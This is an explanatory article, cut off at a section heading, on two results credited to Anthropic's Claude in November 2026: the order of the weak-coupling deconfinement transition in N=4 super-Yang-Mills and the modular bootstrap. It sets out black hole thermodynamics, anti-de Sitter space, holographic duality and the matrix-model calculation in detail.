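# Claude's two results on black holes and quantum gravity, November 2026

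## What was announced, and the physics needed to follow it

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has completed a calculation that physicists set out in 2003. The calculation shows that a well-known switch from hot gas to black hole stays abrupt in a quantum theory whose particles interact only weakly. Claude has also found the exact limit of the simplest form of the modular bootstrap, a method for ruling out candidate theories of quantum gravity by showing that they lead to contradictions.

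Quantum gravity is the theory that physicists hope will unite general relativity, Einstein's account of gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter and the other forces at small scales. Nobody has such a theory yet, and neither result supplies one. Both are mathematical results about idealised universes simpler than ours. Claude did not observe a black hole or discover a new law of nature, as Elia (2026) points out in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*.

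The solution to the first problem appeared in a preprint of 7 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) gives the answer as a single number, b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures how strongly the particles interact. The minus sign makes the switch abrupt. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits the pair with both black hole problems in a list of what they did in pre-release testing. The full account, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), followed on 17 November and credits Fable 5.2, though the preprint mentions only an internal research model. Both preprints are on Hexagon, an online repository for research-level mathematics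 and theoretical computer science that opened in 2026.

Only the first of the two problems can fairly be described as open for decades. The calculation had been outstanding for 23 years, and the question behind it goes back to work by Stephen Hawking and Don Page in 1983. The second problem concerns the limits of the modular bootstrap, which began in 2009 with a paper by the physicist Simeon Hellerman, so it can be at most 17 years old.

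### Why quantum gravity is hard

General relativity describes gravity as the bending of space and time by matter. In quantum mechanics, a particle need not have a definite position. If both theories apply, the shape of spacetime around such a particle should be indefinite too, and theorists would lack the fixed spacetime in which they normally do quantum calculations.

The standard way to build a quantum theory of a force is to start with a rough answer and add ever smaller corrections. Some of these corrections come out infinite. For electromagnetism, a few measured constants, such as the charge and mass of the electron, absorb all the infinities. For gravity, each further round of corrections brings new infinities that require new constants. The theory still works at low energies, where the corrections are tiny, but it can no longer make predictions at around 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts.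 The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 10⁴ billion electronvolts. Experiments therefore offer almost no guidance, and theorists have to rely on consistency instead.

Black holes are the best place to look for inconsistency between the two theories, because both apply there and seem to conflict. In general relativity alone, nothing leaves a black hole, so it should have no temperature. That view changed within a few years, according to the dates in Sorce's *Information theory in the semiclassical limit*. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein argued that the sum of black hole area and the entropy of matter tends to increase. In 1973 James Bardeen, Brandon Carter and Hawking found that black holes obey a version of the first law of thermodynamics. In 1975 Hawking showed that black holes radiate as any hot body does, or "glow", as Ball (2026) puts it in *Stephen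 Hawking's biggest mystery, 50 years on*.

The temperature of the glow is T = ħκ/2π, in units where the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal one. Here ħ is Planck's constant and κ is the surface gravity, roughly the strength of the pull at the hole's edge. Heavier black holes have weaker surface gravity, so they are colder. One with the mass of the Sun would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the big bang is at 2.7 degrees, so it would swamp the glow, and no telescope has seen Hawking's radiation from a real black hole.

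A thing with a temperature also has an entropy, which counts the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. A shuffled pack of cards has more entropy than a sorted one, because far more orderings count as "shuffled". The entropy of a black hole is S = A/4G, where A is the area of its surface, G is Newton's constant and ħ is now also one. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷, compared with roughly 10⁵⁸ for the Sun itself. The dependence on area is odd. Air fills a volume, so doubling a room's size in every direction gives the air in it eight times the entropy, but doubling a black hole's radius only increases its entropy fourfold.

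General relativity does not explain what these arrangements are. *Hawking Radiation and the Information Paradox* sets out a second puzzle. Suppose a black hole forms from matter in a completely specified quantum state, then evaporates into radiation that depends only on temperature. The details of the original state are lost, which quantum mechanics does not allow. A theory of quantum gravity would have to resolve both puzzles, which is much of the reason theorists care about black holes.

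### Anti-de Sitter space

A black hole in otherwise empty space never reaches equilibrium. It loses mass by radiating, which makes it hotter, so it radiates faster. Questions about temperature and phases of matter only make sense for systems in equilibrium, so to ask them about black holes, a theorist first needs a box to keep the radiation in.

Anti-de Sitter space, or AdS, is a universe that confines its contents as a box would. It has constant negative curvature, which means that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. M. C. Escher's *Circle Limit* prints show a slice of such a space flattened onto paper. The figures shrink and crowd together without end towards the rim, although in the true geometry they are all the same size. The curvature pulls everything back towards the centre. A ball thrown from the centre always returns, and it takes the same time however hard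 it is thrown, much as a marble does in a smooth bowl. A flash of light does reach the edge, which is infinitely far away in distance, but it returns in a finite time as measured by a clock at the centre.

So a black hole in AdS can stay at the same temperature as the radiation around it forever. Our universe has no edge that sends light back, and its expansion is speeding up. Theorists use AdS because they can calculate in it, and because some of what they learn about black holes there may also apply in our universe.

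### Holographic duality

Another reason for using AdS matters more for these two results. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory with gravity inside AdS is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary, which has one dimension fewer. Physicists call this holographic duality, after the flat film of a hologram that holds a three-dimensional image. In his proposal, the two theories describe the same system, so anything that happens in one has a counterpart in the other. A black hole in AdS, for example, corresponds to a hot plasma on the boundary with the same temperature and entropy. The puzzle about area then looks less strange, since the plasma has one dimension fewer to spread out in.

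Theorists can also use the duality to study the missing information. In *A Reverse Black Hole Information Problem*, De Boer, Hollander and Rolph (2026) built states of the boundary theory that correspond to two packets of particles colliding inside AdS and forming a black hole, which then evaporates. The boundary theory is an ordinary quantum theory and loses no information, so the reverse problem is to explain why the radiation inside AdS looks as though information has gone missing.

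Nobody has proved the duality in general. Theorists trust it because it has passed a great many checks, mostly of quantities that high symmetry protects from change.

The theory on the boundary is a conformal field theory, or CFT, meaning a quantum field theory that looks the same at every length scale. Iron comes close to this at 770 °C, the temperature at which it stops being magnetic. Its atoms act like small magnets, and at that temperature they line up in patches of all sizes, with smaller patches inside larger ones. A magnified picture of one corner would look much like a picture of the whole. Most theories lack this property. The mass of the electron, for instance, sets a length above which physics is different than below it.

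In the first of Claude's results, the CFT is also a gauge theory, the kind of theory that describes the forces between elementary particles. A familiar example is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. Each quark carries one of three kinds of charge, called colours, and particles called gluons carry the force between quarks. A gluon carries a colour and an anticolour, which gives 3² − 1 = 8 kinds of gluon. Theorists can choose any number of colours N, which gives N² − 1 kinds of gluon, or 9,999 for N = 100.

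The particular theory is N=4 super-Yang-Mills. The 4 is the number of supersymmetries, which relate particles of matter to particles of force, and is unrelated to the number of colours. Besides gluons, the theory contains four kinds of matter particle and six simpler fields, each with as many colour combinations as the gluons have. No experiment has found evidence that the theory describes nature. Physicists study it because its symmetry makes calculations unusually manageable, and because it is the dual of gravity in five-dimensional AdS, the best-studied case of Maldacena's proposal.

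### Large N and the 't Hooft coupling

Two numbers control the theory. One is N, the number of colours, which theorists usually let grow without limit. Gerard 't Hooft showed in 1974 that this makes a gauge theory simpler. Physicists organise their calculations using diagrams of particle interactions, and when N is large, only the diagrams that can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing matter. The contributions from the rest shrink as 1/N², which is one ninth for three colours and one ten-thousandth for a hundred. On the gravity side, 1/N² sets the strength of Newton's constant, so quantum fluctuations of spacetime become negligible when there are many colours.

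The large-N limit also makes phase transitions possible. The boundary of AdS has a finite size, and in a finite system with finitely many parts, every quantity changes smoothly with temperature, though sometimes very fast. A single molecule of water cannot boil, but a cupful can, for practical purposes, because it has about 10²⁵ molecules. In the gauge theory, the growing number of colours plays the same role as the number of molecules in the cup.

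The other number is the 't Hooft coupling, λ = g²N, where g measures how strongly individual particles interact. The factor of N appears because a particle can interact through any of the N colours, and the contributions add up. If g² = 0.001, then with 100 colours λ is 0.1 and the particles interact weakly. With 10,000 colours λ is 10 and they interact strongly, even though g is the same.

On the gravity side, λ means something quite different. The full theory there is string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings, and λ fixes the size of the universe compared with the strings in it:

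L/ℓ = λ^(1/4)

Here L is the radius of curvature of AdS, the distance over which its curvature becomes noticeable, and ℓ is the length of a string. If λ is 10,000, L is ten times ℓ. The strings then behave nearly like points, spacetime is smooth, and general relativity is a good approximation. The first correction to it is proportional to λ^(−3/2), which in this case is one in a million. If λ is 0.0001, the strings are ten times longer than the radius of curvature, and it no longer makes sense to speak of the shape of the space they move in. *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (Reed 2026) describes this as the point where the gravity calculation becomes impossible, while the calculation in the quantum theory remains possible in principle.

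It remains possible because, when λ is small, a gauge theorist can write the answer as a series in powers of λ and stop after a few terms. If λ is 0.01, the first correction is roughly one per cent and the second roughly one per cent of that. If λ is 10,000, each term tends to be larger than the last, so the series is useless.

Each description is therefore easy to use where the other is hard. A physicist who is stuck on a strongly interacting plasma can study a black hole instead. But the duality is difficult to test, because there is almost no range of λ in which physicists can do both calculations and compare them. A weaker test is to do the gravity calculation at large λ and the gauge theory calculation at small λ, and see whether both show the same behaviour. Claude's first result is a comparison of this sort. Elia notes that it leaves open what happens at intermediate λ.

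The second result concerns a universe with two dimensions of space and one of time. Gravity is simpler there because gravitational waves cannot exist, but black holes can, and they still have a temperature and an entropy. The dual theory is a two-dimensional CFT. Such theories have so much symmetry that theorists can sometimes prove that no CFT with certain properties exists. By duality, a theory of gravity with the corresponding properties is then impossible too. The modular bootstrap works this way, and it does not depend on λ being large or small.

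### Abrupt and continuous transitions

The first result depends on a distinction between two kinds of phase transition. The abrupt kind is called first-order, and boiling is an example. At 100 °C, water turns from liquid to steam and its volume jumps by a factor of about 1,600. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as bringing it from freezing to boiling. The temperature stays at 100 °C during the change, while liquid and steam exist side by side.

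Iron loses its magnetism through a continuous transition. As the metal warms, its magnetisation weakens, reaching zero at 770 °C without a jump. The magnetic and non-magnetic phases are identical at that point, so turning one into the other takes no extra heat, and the two never exist side by side.

Physicists explain the difference with a quantity called the free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. A system held at a fixed temperature settles into the state where F is lowest. F can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is a state the system could be in. For water near 100 °C, the landscape has two valleys, one for liquid and one for steam. Heating lowers the steam valley relative to the liquid one, and at 100 °C they are equally deep. Above 100 °C, the lowest point jumps to the steam valley, and the water has to cross a ridge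 to get there. This is why very still water in a smooth cup can stay liquid for a while above 100 °C and then boil all at once.

For iron above 770 °C there is a single valley, at zero magnetisation. As the iron cools below that temperature, the middle of the valley floor rises, leaving two shallow dips, one for each direction in which the iron can be magnetised. The dips move apart gradually, so the lowest point shifts without jumping.

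Hawking and Page found in 1983 that the change from hot gas to black hole in AdS is the abrupt kind, with two separate valleys. Their calculation assumed a smooth spacetime, so under the duality it holds only where λ is large. In 1999 physicists found that the gauge theory also has a transition at small λ, but could not tell which kind. The 2003 study left two possibilities, which EconoTimes describes as one first-order transition or two continuous ones.

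## The Hawking-Page transition as gravity describes it

In 1983 Hawking and Page worked out what AdS contains at a given temperature. It can hold either a thin gas of gravitons (the particles of gravity) and other light particles, or a black hole in equilibrium with its own radiation. The system settles into whichever has the lower free energy, F = E − TS. A black hole has far more energy than the gas, but also far more entropy. Because the entropy is multiplied by T, it outweighs the energy only at high temperatures, so the gas has the lower free energy at low temperatures and the black hole has it at high ones.

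Hawking and Page did the calculation in four-dimensional spacetime. The version relevant to Claude's result is five-dimensional, because N=4 super-Yang-Mills is dual to gravity in five-dimensional AdS. The steps are the same, and the numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

### Small and large black holes

The geometry around a black hole in five-dimensional AdS depends on one function of the distance x from the centre:

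f(x) = x²/L² + 1 − m/x²

Here L is the AdS radius and m is proportional to the mass of the hole. A clock at x runs at √f times the rate of a clock at the centre of empty AdS. The edge of the hole, or horizon, is at the radius r where f falls to zero, so m = r² + r⁴/L².

Hawking's formula for the temperature needs the surface gravity, which is half the slope of f at the horizon. The slope there is 4r/L² + 2/r, so in units where ħ is one,

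T = r/(πL²) + 1/(2πr) = (2r² + L²)/(2πrL²)

If r is much smaller than L, the term 1/(2πr) dominates. The curvature of AdS has little effect on such a small hole, which gets hotter as it shrinks, like a black hole in our universe. If r is much larger than L, the term r/(πL²) dominates and the hole gets hotter as it grows. The temperature has a minimum of √2/(πL), or about 0.450/L, at r = L/√2. Below that temperature, AdS can contain only gas.

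Above the minimum temperature, there are two possible black holes at each temperature, one smaller than L/√2 and one larger. The small one is unstable. If it absorbs slightly more radiation than it emits, it grows and becomes cooler than its surroundings, so it absorbs still more until it reaches the size of the large one. If it emits slightly more than it absorbs, it shrinks, heats up and evaporates. The large one is stable against such fluctuations. When it absorbs too much, it becomes hotter than its surroundings and radiates the surplus away.

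Very small holes have a further instability. String theory requires ten dimensions, and in Maldacena's proposal the five outside AdS form a sphere, also of radius L. The black holes described here spread evenly over that sphere. According to *Hedgehog black holes and the Polyakov loop at strong coupling* (Headrick, 2007), a hole with r below about 0.426L tends to become unevenly spread.

### Comparing the free energies

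A large black hole can be stable against small disturbances and still have a higher free energy than the gas. To compare their free energies, theorists treat a quantum system at temperature T as one in which time runs around a circle of circumference 1/T, which is mathematically equivalent. Each spacetime that fits such a circle has a number called the action, I. Its free energy is F = TI, so the spacetime with the smallest action has the lowest free energy and dominates.

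The action of each of these spacetimes is its volume times a constant. Both volumes are infinite, but their difference is finite. *Anti-de Sitter Space, Thermal Phase Transition, And Confinement In Gauge Theories* (Witten, 1998) calculates this difference for any number of dimensions. It cuts both spacetimes off at the same large distance, subtracts one volume from the other, and then moves the cutoff to infinity.

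In five dimensions two contributions survive. The black hole spacetime has no region inside the horizon, which reduces its volume by an amount proportional to r⁴. The hole also slows clocks slightly, even at the cutoff. For the temperatures to match there, empty AdS needs a slightly shorter circle of time, which reduces its volume by an amount proportional to (r²L² + r⁴)/2. The black hole's volume minus that of empty AdS is therefore proportional to

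(r²L² + r⁴)/2 − r⁴ = r²(L² − r²)/2

This is positive if r is less than L and negative if r is greater. Newton's constant in this theory is πL³/2N², where N is the number of colours in the dual gauge theory. With that value, the free energy of the black hole is

F = (N²/4L) × (r²/L²) × (1 − r²/L²)

Empty AdS, which here represents the gas, has F = 0. The gas actually has a small free energy, but it does not grow with the number of colours N, so it is negligible when N is large.

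| Horizon radius r | Temperature (in units of 1/L) | Energy (N²/L) | Entropy (N²) | Free energy (N²/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/4 | 0.716 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| L/2 | 0.477 | 0.234 | 0.393 | 0.047 |
| L/√2 | 0.450 | 0.563 | 1.111 | 0.063 |
| L | 0.477 | 1.500 | 3.142 | 0 |
| 2L | 0.716 | 15.000 | 25.133 | −3.000 |

The first and last rows describe the two black holes that can exist at a temperature of 0.716/L. The large one has a negative free energy, so it is the stable phase. The small one has a positive free energy, as every small black hole does, so it is never the stable phase.

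The free energies of the gas and the black hole cross at r = L, where T = 3/(2πL), or about 0.477/L. This temperature, called the Hawking-Page temperature, is only 6 per cent above the minimum temperature for a black hole. In four dimensions the gap is 15 per cent, according to the formulas in *Hawking—Page Universality, Thermodynamic Dipoles and Categorical Defects* (Torrente-Lujan, 2026).

### Why the transition is abrupt

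At the crossing, the black hole already has radius L, unlike the magnetisation of cooling iron, which grows from zero. At radius r, its entropy is πN²(r/L)³, which follows from the formula in *Large N Strong/Weak Coupling Phase Transition and the Correspondence Principle* (Gao and Li, 1998). When the temperature passes 0.477/L, the entropy therefore jumps from a number that does not depend on N to πN², or about 31,000 for 100 colours.

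The energy also jumps, by 3N²/2L. The system must absorb this much heat to turn gas into a black hole, just as boiling water must absorb heat to become steam. The heat equals the temperature times the jump in entropy. The transition is called "first-order" because the entropy, which jumps, is the rate at which free energy falls as temperature rises, and that rate is a first derivative. The free energy itself is continuous at the transition, but its slope changes suddenly.

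In the two-valley landscape, the gas sits at the bottom of one valley and the large black hole at the bottom of the other. The small black hole sits at the top of the ridge between them, so a slight push in either direction sends it down. At the Hawking-Page temperature the valleys are equally deep, and the small hole has radius L/2 and free energy 3N²/(64L). A random fluctuation has to supply that much free energy to carry the system over the ridge. The probability is roughly e^(−πN²/32), or about one in 18,000 for ten colours and one in 10⁴²⁶ for a hundred.

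So a black hole that cools slowly through the transition can survive for a long time as a supercooled phase, like water that stays liquid below 0 °C. It cannot survive below 0.450/L, where its valley disappears, so it can supercool by at most 5.7 per cent. Physicists also use the five-dimensional calculation as a model for transitions that may have happened in the early universe. *Localised Horizons and Holographic Thermodynamics* (Agrawal, Kane and Loladze, 2026) explains that the amount of supercooling in such a transition strongly affects the gravitational waves it would produce.

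### Deconfinement

If holographic duality is right, the gas and the black hole must each correspond to a phase of N=4 super-Yang-Mills. Witten identified the transition between them as deconfinement. In ordinary matter, quarks and gluons are confined, meaning they occur only in combinations whose colours cancel, such as protons. At about two trillion degrees, protons melt, and the quarks and gluons form a plasma in which they can move separately.

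One sign of deconfinement is how the free energy depends on the number of colours, N. The boundary of five-dimensional AdS is a three-dimensional sphere, and on a sphere the total colour charge must be zero, because field lines that leave a charge can end only on an opposite charge. At low temperatures the gauge theory therefore contains a few particles in colourless combinations, and the number of such combinations hardly depends on N. Two gluons, for example, can form a colourless pair in only one way, whether there are three colours or a hundred. The free energy is then of order 1, so it stays about the same size as N grows. In the hot phase, all N² − 1 kinds of gluon contribute separately, so the free energy is of order N². Likewise, on the gravity side, the gas has a free energy of order 1 and the black hole has one of order N².

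Another sign of which phase the theory is in is the free energy needed to add a single quark from outside. It is infinite in a confined phase, because nothing can cancel the quark's colour, and finite in a deconfined phase, because the plasma can screen that colour. On the gravity side, such a quark is the end of a string that hangs from the boundary into AdS. The string can end on the horizon if there is a black hole, but it has nowhere to end if there is only gas, so a single quark is then impossible. Headrick adds that this argument strictly holds only for infinitely many colours.

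The low-temperature phase only partly resembles confinement in ordinary matter. Witten notes that its free energy is small merely because the total colour on a sphere must be zero. In infinite flat space, N=4 super-Yang-Mills does not confine and has no phase transition. The theory is conformal, so it has no length scale of its own to distinguish one temperature from another, and it is in the black hole phase at every temperature above absolute zero. On a sphere, the radius provides a length to compare the temperature with. If that radius is also L, the transition temperature is 3/(2πL) in the gauge theory too.

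When the black hole is very large, its temperature is nearly proportional to r and its entropy is proportional to r³, so the entropy grows as T³, as it does for a hot plasma in three dimensions of space. This further supports the identification, although the numerical factors differ. Landsteiner (1999), in *String Corrections to the Hawking-Page Phase Transition*, cites an earlier finding that the black hole has exactly three quarters of the entropy of a plasma whose particles do not interact. The two entropies do not conflict, because the black hole's applies when λ is infinite and the plasma's when λ is zero. But the difference shows that a number from the gravity calculation can be wrong by a quarter when particles interact weakly.

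### Where the calculation fails

Everything above treats spacetime as smooth and strings as points, which requires N to be large and L to be much longer than a string. Since L is λ^(1/4) times the string length, λ must also be large.

Gao and Li worked out the first effect of the strings' length on the transition. They took a shortcut, using the shape of the black hole without correcting it for the strings. Landsteiner included that correction and got the same transition temperature:

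T = (3/2πL) × (1 − 6.01 λ^(−3/2))

When λ is 10,000, this lowers the temperature by six parts in a million. When λ is 100, the reduction is still only 0.6 per cent, although L is just over three times the length of a string. When λ is 10, the reduction is 19 per cent, and at about 3.3 the formula gives a transition temperature of zero. That zero is not reliable, because the formula leaves out further corrections that are no longer small at this value of λ. When λ is 1, a string is as long as the AdS radius, and a horizon of radius L is no longer meaningful.

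The gravity calculation therefore gives no reliable answer for small λ. The total colour on a sphere must be zero, and Witten showed that this rule gives a free energy of order 1 at low temperatures even when the particles interact weakly. So the free energy must still change from order 1 to order N² as the temperature rises, but whether it does so abruptly at small λ has to be worked out in the gauge theory. Gao and Li later guessed that the transition disappears at small λ, reasoning that a theory of about N² non-interacting fields should have a free energy of order N² at every temperature, but they overlooked the colour rule.

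## The question left open in 2003: abrupt or gradual at weak coupling

When λ is zero, the particles of N=4 super-Yang-Mills do not interact, and theorists can calculate the theory's behaviour exactly at every temperature. Sundborg (1999), in *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory*, did this on a three-dimensional sphere and found that deconfinement happens even without forces between the particles, because the total colour must still be zero. Aharony, Marsano and colleagues (2003), in *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition in Weakly Coupled Large N Gauge Theories*, rederived his results before learning of his paper, then asked what changes when λ is small but not zero. They showed that the answer depends on the sign of a number, b, and wrote that they were already calculating it.

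### Counting colourless states

A field on a sphere can vibrate only in certain patterns, as a bell can sound only certain notes, and each pattern has a fixed energy. Theorists call a particle in one of these patterns a letter. On a sphere of radius L, the lightest letters of N=4 super-Yang-Mills come from its six simpler fields and have energy 1/L. The next 16 letters come from the matter particles and have energy 3/(2L). The 30 letters after that have energy 2/L and include the lightest gluons.

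Each letter has a colour and an anticolour, so it cannot appear alone. Letters can form a colourless state by joining in a closed chain, where each letter's anticolour cancels the colour of the next. The number of different chains grows very quickly with their length. If there were only two letters, each with one unit of energy, there would be 108 chains of ten letters and 52,488 of twenty, and in general roughly 2^E/E chains with energy E.

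At temperature T, each state of energy E has a weight of e^(−E/T). In the two-letter example, the chains of energy E therefore have a total weight of about (2e^(−1/T))^E/E. If T is below 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, this total shrinks as E grows, so long chains are rare. If T is higher, it grows without limit and the sum over all chains is infinite. This threshold is called the Hagedorn temperature.

For the full theory, the factor 2e^(−1/T) becomes the combined weight of all the letters:

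z(x) = 6x + 16x^(3/2) + 30x² + 48x^(5/2) + …, where x = e^(−1/LT)

The sum over chains becomes infinite when z(x) = 1. With t = √x, the series for z(x) adds up to (6t² − 2t³)/(1 − t)³. Setting this equal to one gives (1 + t)(1 − 4t + t²) = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is t = 2 − √3. So x is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072, and the Hagedorn temperature is about 0.380/L. This is a fifth below the Hawking-Page temperature of 0.477/L, which applies when λ is very large.

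String theory has the same exponential growth, because a string can vibrate in more ways as its energy increases. Aharony and colleagues see this as evidence that even a weakly interacting gauge theory has an equivalent description in terms of strings, in which each chain of letters corresponds to one string.

The infinite sum cannot be the full answer, because a system with a finite number of colours can reach any temperature, given enough heat. The counting above assumes that every chain is a different state, but with N colours, a long enough chain is a combination of shorter ones. The exponential growth therefore stops at energies of order N². Theorists need a way of counting that includes this limit on growth to find out what happens above the Hagedorn temperature.

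### One matrix in place of all the fields

The method uses a unitary matrix U, an N × N table of numbers that rotates the N colours into one another. A rotation leaves colourless states unchanged and multiplies other states by factors that average to zero over all possible rotations. A theorist can therefore let the letters combine freely, apply a rotation U, and average over every U to keep only the colourless states.

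A single letter contributes a factor |tr U|² to this average. The trace, tr U, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and it appears twice because the letter has both a colour and an anticolour. The total weight of all the colourless states, called the partition function, is then

Z = ∫ dU exp( N² [ z(x)|u₁|² + z₂|u₂|²/2 + z₃|u₃|²/3 + … ] )

Here uₙ = tr Uⁿ/N, and zₙ is the letter sum z evaluated at xⁿ, with a minus sign for the matter particles when n is even. The formula is exact for any number of colours when λ is zero. It leaves one matrix, U, to integrate over instead of an infinite number of fields.

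The N eigenvalues of a unitary matrix are points on a circle of radius one, and u₁ is their average position. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, their average is at the centre and u₁ is zero, while |u₁| is one if they are all at the same place.

Two effects compete to arrange the points. Very few matrices have eigenvalues close together, which acts as a repulsion between the points and does not depend on temperature. The letters produce an attraction, which strengthens as the temperature rises and more letters appear. Together they give an action

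I = N² [ (1 − z(x))|u₁|² + (1 − z₂)|u₂|²/2 + … ]

in which each 1 comes from the repulsion and each z from the attraction. As on the gravity side, the free energy is F = TI, and when N is large the system settles where I is smallest.

Aharony and colleagues also derived the formula in a second way, which gives U a physical meaning. They treated temperature as a circle of time, as Hawking and Page did, and averaged over the fields one at a time. This is straightforward for nearly all the vibrations on a sphere, because they need a minimum energy. The exception is a part of the gluon field that is constant over the whole sphere and needs no energy. U is built from this part and describes how a quark's colour would change if the quark went once around the circle of time.

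This connects u₁ to confinement. The value of u₁ is zero in the confined phase, where adding a single quark would take infinite free energy, and non-zero in the deconfined phase, so |u₁| plays the role that magnetisation plays in iron. The points can bunch together at any angle on the circle, just as iron can be magnetised in any direction, so averaging u₁ over all angles gives zero in both phases. The size |u₁| does not depend on the angle, so it still distinguishes the two phases.

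### Why the free theory is on the borderline

Below the Hagedorn temperature, z(x) is less than one and every coefficient in the action is positive. The action is smallest when all the uₙ are zero, so the points spread evenly and the theory is confined. As the temperature rises, the coefficient of |u₁|² falls and reaches zero at the Hagedorn temperature. The other coefficients are still well above zero there. The coefficient of |u₂|², for example, is 0.487, only slightly below its value of 0.5 at absolute zero.

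At exactly the Hagedorn temperature, u₁ can change without raising the free energy as long as the other uₙ stay at zero. The density of points at angle θ is then proportional to 1 + 2|u₁| cos θ. When |u₁| is 1/2, the density is zero on the side of the circle opposite the bunch. The density cannot be negative, so a larger |u₁| would require a gap with no points in it. A gap makes u₂ and the others non-zero, which raises the free energy.

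The free energy therefore has its minimum at |u₁| = 0 below the Hagedorn temperature. At the Hagedorn temperature, it is constant from |u₁| = 0 to |u₁| = 1/2. Just above that temperature, it slopes downwards over this range and its minimum is at about 1/2, so |u₁| jumps from 0 to 1/2.

By the usual definition this makes the transition first-order. The entropy jumps by about 0.988N², and the system absorbs heat equal to 3N²/8L, exactly a quarter of what the gravity calculation gives. But the free energy never has two minima with a barrier between them, so the confined phase cannot survive above the transition as superheated water can. It becomes unstable at the transition itself, as in a continuous transition.

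*A First Order Deconfinement Transition in Large N Yang-Mills Theory* (Aharony, Marsano and colleagues, 2005) describes the free theory as lying exactly on the border between an abrupt and a gradual transition. A marble can rest anywhere on a perfectly level table, but the slightest warp makes it settle in a particular place. Interactions between the particles, however weak, act like that warp, so the free theory alone does not determine which kind of transition the interacting theory has.

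### The quartic coefficient

The simplest warp that the theory's symmetry allows is a term in |u₁|⁴. Near the Hagedorn temperature, which from here on means its value at the given λ, the action becomes

I = N² ( m|u₁|² + b|u₁|⁴ )

Here m is approximately K(T_H − T), where T_H is the Hagedorn temperature and K is a positive number. In the free N=4 theory, m is 1 − z(x) and K is about 10.4L. The number b is the quartic coefficient. A |u₁|³ term cannot appear, because the action must stay the same when all the points rotate around the circle together. Higher powers appear, starting with |u₁|⁶, but the |u₁|⁶ term is proportional to λ⁴, so it hardly matters at small λ unless b is zero.

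Interactions first contribute to the action in proportion to λ, but b is proportional to λ². This difference comes from the flat diagrams that dominate when N is large. Each gluon in these diagrams is drawn as a double line, with one edge for its colour and one for its anticolour. A flat diagram with k loops has k + 1 closed edges, and each closed edge supplies one trace of some power of U.

The term |u₁|⁴ contains four traces, two of U and two of its inverse, so it needs a diagram with at least three loops. A one-loop diagram has no factor of λ, and each further loop adds one, so a three-loop diagram is proportional to λ². An edge can also supply a trace that does not depend on U, so two-loop diagrams correct m in proportion to λ. This correction shifts the Hagedorn temperature slightly but does not produce a |u₁|⁴ term.

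There is also an indirect contribution to b. Two-loop diagrams produce a term with three traces, which links u₁² to u₂. The relevant part of the action, divided by N², is

k|u₂|² + λj(u₁²ū₂ + ū₁²u₂) + λ²a|u₁|⁴

where a bar means the complex conjugate. The stiffness k is the 0.487 found above, j comes from two-loop diagrams, and a comes from three-loop diagrams. When u₁ moves away from zero, u₂ adjusts to make the action as small as possible, which happens at u₂ = −λju₁²/k. Putting this back in gives

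b = λ²(a − j²/k)

The indirect part can only lower b, since letting u₂ adjust never raises the minimum. If a were negative or zero, b could not be positive. If a is positive, the sign of b depends on whether a is larger than j²/k, so determining it requires accurate values of both quantities.

### What each sign would mean

If b is positive, the floor curves upwards at the Hagedorn temperature. Heating the system further makes m negative, and the lowest point moves smoothly away from zero, to |u₁|² = K(T − T_H)/2b. The transition is continuous, or second-order, like the magnetic transition in iron, and it happens exactly at the Hagedorn temperature.

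A second transition follows at T = T_H + b/2K, where |u₁| reaches 1/2 and a gap begins to open among the points on the circle. This transition is even gentler than the first. It is third-order, meaning that the free energy and its first two derivatives are continuous and only the third derivative jumps.

Between the two transitions there would be an extra phase, in which the points are unevenly spread but leave no gap. *Dominant Young Diagrams in Matrix Models and Partial Deconfinement* (Shimada and Watanabe, 2026) describes a recent interpretation of this phase: some of the colours have deconfined and the others have not. The confined and deconfined phases would share the same space, unlike water and steam in a kettle, and differ only in which colours they involve.

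If b is negative, the action curves downwards at larger |u₁|, and a second minimum forms at |u₁| = 1/2 while the first is still stable. The action there is N²(m/4 − |b|/16), which falls to zero when m = |b|/4. The system therefore jumps from |u₁| = 0 to |u₁| = 1/2 in a single first-order transition at T = T_H − |b|/4K, slightly below the Hagedorn temperature. This time a barrier separates the two minima. At the transition temperature its top is at |u₁| = 0.354, where the action is N²|b|/64.

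The sequence of events on heating is then the same as for a black hole in AdS:

| Event as temperature rises | Gauge theory at small λ, if b is negative | Gravity, at large λ |
|---|---|---|
| Second valley appears | T_H − \|b\|/2K | 0.450/L |
| Valleys are equally deep | T_H − \|b\|/4K | 0.477/L |
| First valley disappears | T_H, close to 0.380/L | about 0.11 λ^(1/4)/L |

The last entry in the gravity column is the Hagedorn temperature of strings in AdS. It rises without limit as λ grows, so at large λ the black hole becomes the dominant phase long before the gas of strings becomes unstable. The top of the ridge corresponds to the small, unstable black hole. At small λ, the gauge theory calculation would describe an unstable black hole smaller than a string.

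Aharony and colleagues drew the simplest phase diagram for each sign of b. If b is negative, a single line of first-order transitions can run from weakly interacting particles to black holes in smooth spacetime. The system would then change phase below the Hagedorn temperature at every nonzero λ, so very long strings would never dominate its behaviour.

With b positive, the transition would have to change from continuous to abrupt at some intermediate value of λ, probably around one. The extra phase would need a counterpart on the gravity side. Since a non-zero |u₁| corresponds to a horizon, Aharony and colleagues suggested it would be a set of "mysterious new stable black holes". Neither diagram is certain even when the sign of b is known, because other transitions could occur at intermediate λ.

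### The sign in simpler theories

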